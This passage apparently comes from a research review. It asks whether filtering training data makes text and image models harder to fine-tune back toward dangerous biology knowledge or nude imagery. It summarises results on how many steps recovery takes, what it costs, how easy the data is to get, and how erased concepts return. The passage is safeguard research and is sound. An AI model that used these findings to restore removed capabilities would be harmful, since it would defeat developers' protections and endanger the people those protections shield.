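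Shilov and colleagues reached a similar result during the original training. Their method let the biology articles change only a small reserved part of the network, which they deleted afterwards. The resulting model took 350 steps to recover, the same as the strictly filtered one, even though it had trained on every biology article. Resistance to fine-tuning seems to depend on whether the released weights still hold the learned structure, and filtering is one way to make sure they do not.

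### Where the advantage ended

Filtering did little to stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant summary, and the filtered models did well when given it. Circuit breaking worked better because it also interferes with a model's use of such text. Combining the two defences made up for the weaknesses of each, but no model withstood fine-tuning followed by questions that included the summary.

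The benefit also depends on what the filter removes. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can learn from almost anything. They offer this as a hypothesis because the two sets of models differed in other ways.

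The longest test, by O'Brien and colleagues, took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost roughly $100 at the price the bigASP developer usually paid. They acknowledge that someone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more, and they expect good training text to be the main obstacle. The 24,453 specialist documents they used for fine-tuning belong to a wider set of data and tests, on which its makers reported spending more than $200,000.

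### Whether the results apply to images

The main argument for applying these results to images is that suppression leaves knowledge of a concept in the model. Like unlearned language models, erased image models can regain a concept from training that does not show it, as when nudity returned after fine-tuning on cartoons. Lee and colleagues' explanation does not depend on language, so it should also apply to an erased generator that still has the shapes and textures of a nude in its weights. Textual inversion failed on the art-free model, which also suggests that a thoroughly filtered image model lacks something that erasure usually leaves in place.

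A filtered image model would therefore probably take longer to fine-tune toward sexual content than one treated with a gentle erasure method such as ESD. This is less certain for harsher methods, because in *UNO*'s test on handwritten digits, the unlearned generators relearned the digit less than the generator trained without it.

The size of the advantage is much harder to generalize from text models to image models. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on about 0.06% as many tokens as in the original training, and their filtered text models resisted the fine-tuning. Creţu and colleagues' fine-tuning took about 0.06% of the time needed to train their image models, and the models regained almost all of their ability to generate pictures of children. The comparison is rough, because Creţu and colleagues' filter missed many more of its targets and the two groups measured recovery differently.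 But it shows that a result from text models gives little reassurance about image models.

One reason for the difference may be that facts are largely separate. A model that learns how one virus spreads does not thereby learn how another does, so it needs training text about each. Pictures of nudes have much more in common, and each helps teach the same basic anatomy. A filtered model can usually draw the rest of the body already, and even the unfamiliar cartoon character took only 200 pictures to learn.

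An image can also succeed despite small errors, because a viewer will still recognize a nude with clumsy anatomy. A language model that answers a factual question wrongly has failed. In O'Brien and colleagues' terms, simple nudity may be closer to a general tendency than to precise knowledge. Unusual acts and poses are more like precise knowledge, because a model may need separate examples of each.

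Sexual images are easy to obtain, so the obstacle O'Brien and colleagues relied on most, the difficulty of collecting suitable training data, is largely absent. Anyone fine-tuning a filtered image model can collect thousands of suitable pictures without expert help, and captioning them takes far less specialist knowledge than assembling a collection of scientific papers.

The way image filters work supports the same conclusion. They normally keep or discard a whole picture, which resembles dropping whole documents, the weakest of the three methods in Rathi and Radford's tests. Replacing single tokens has no obvious equivalent in ordinary image filtering, though a developer could try blanking out parts of a picture. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, removing three neighbouring subjects added only 25 steps. Removing related pictures might help more, because they probably teach an image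 model more about nudity than chemistry articles teach a language model about biology, but doing so would also remove many harmless pictures of people.

Filtering might protect image models better than language models in one respect. A language model can use a missing fact as soon as someone puts it in the prompt, but an example picture was not enough to make up for the missing training in Ren and colleagues' art-free model. They tried StyleAligned and StyleID, which take a style from an example picture without any training, and both struggled. These methods were designed for models that had already learned about art, however, and a model built to work from reference pictures might do better.

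The language experiments also used a stricter test of recovery. Shilov and colleagues and Rathi and Radford fine-tuned until a model predicted text across the whole subject as well as an unfiltered one. Creţu and colleagues counted recognizable pictures, which did not capture the lasting difference in apparent age. An image experiment that required models to match the full range and quality of an unfiltered model might therefore show an advantage for filtering, even if a filtered model and an erased one took about equally long to produce a first recognizable nude.
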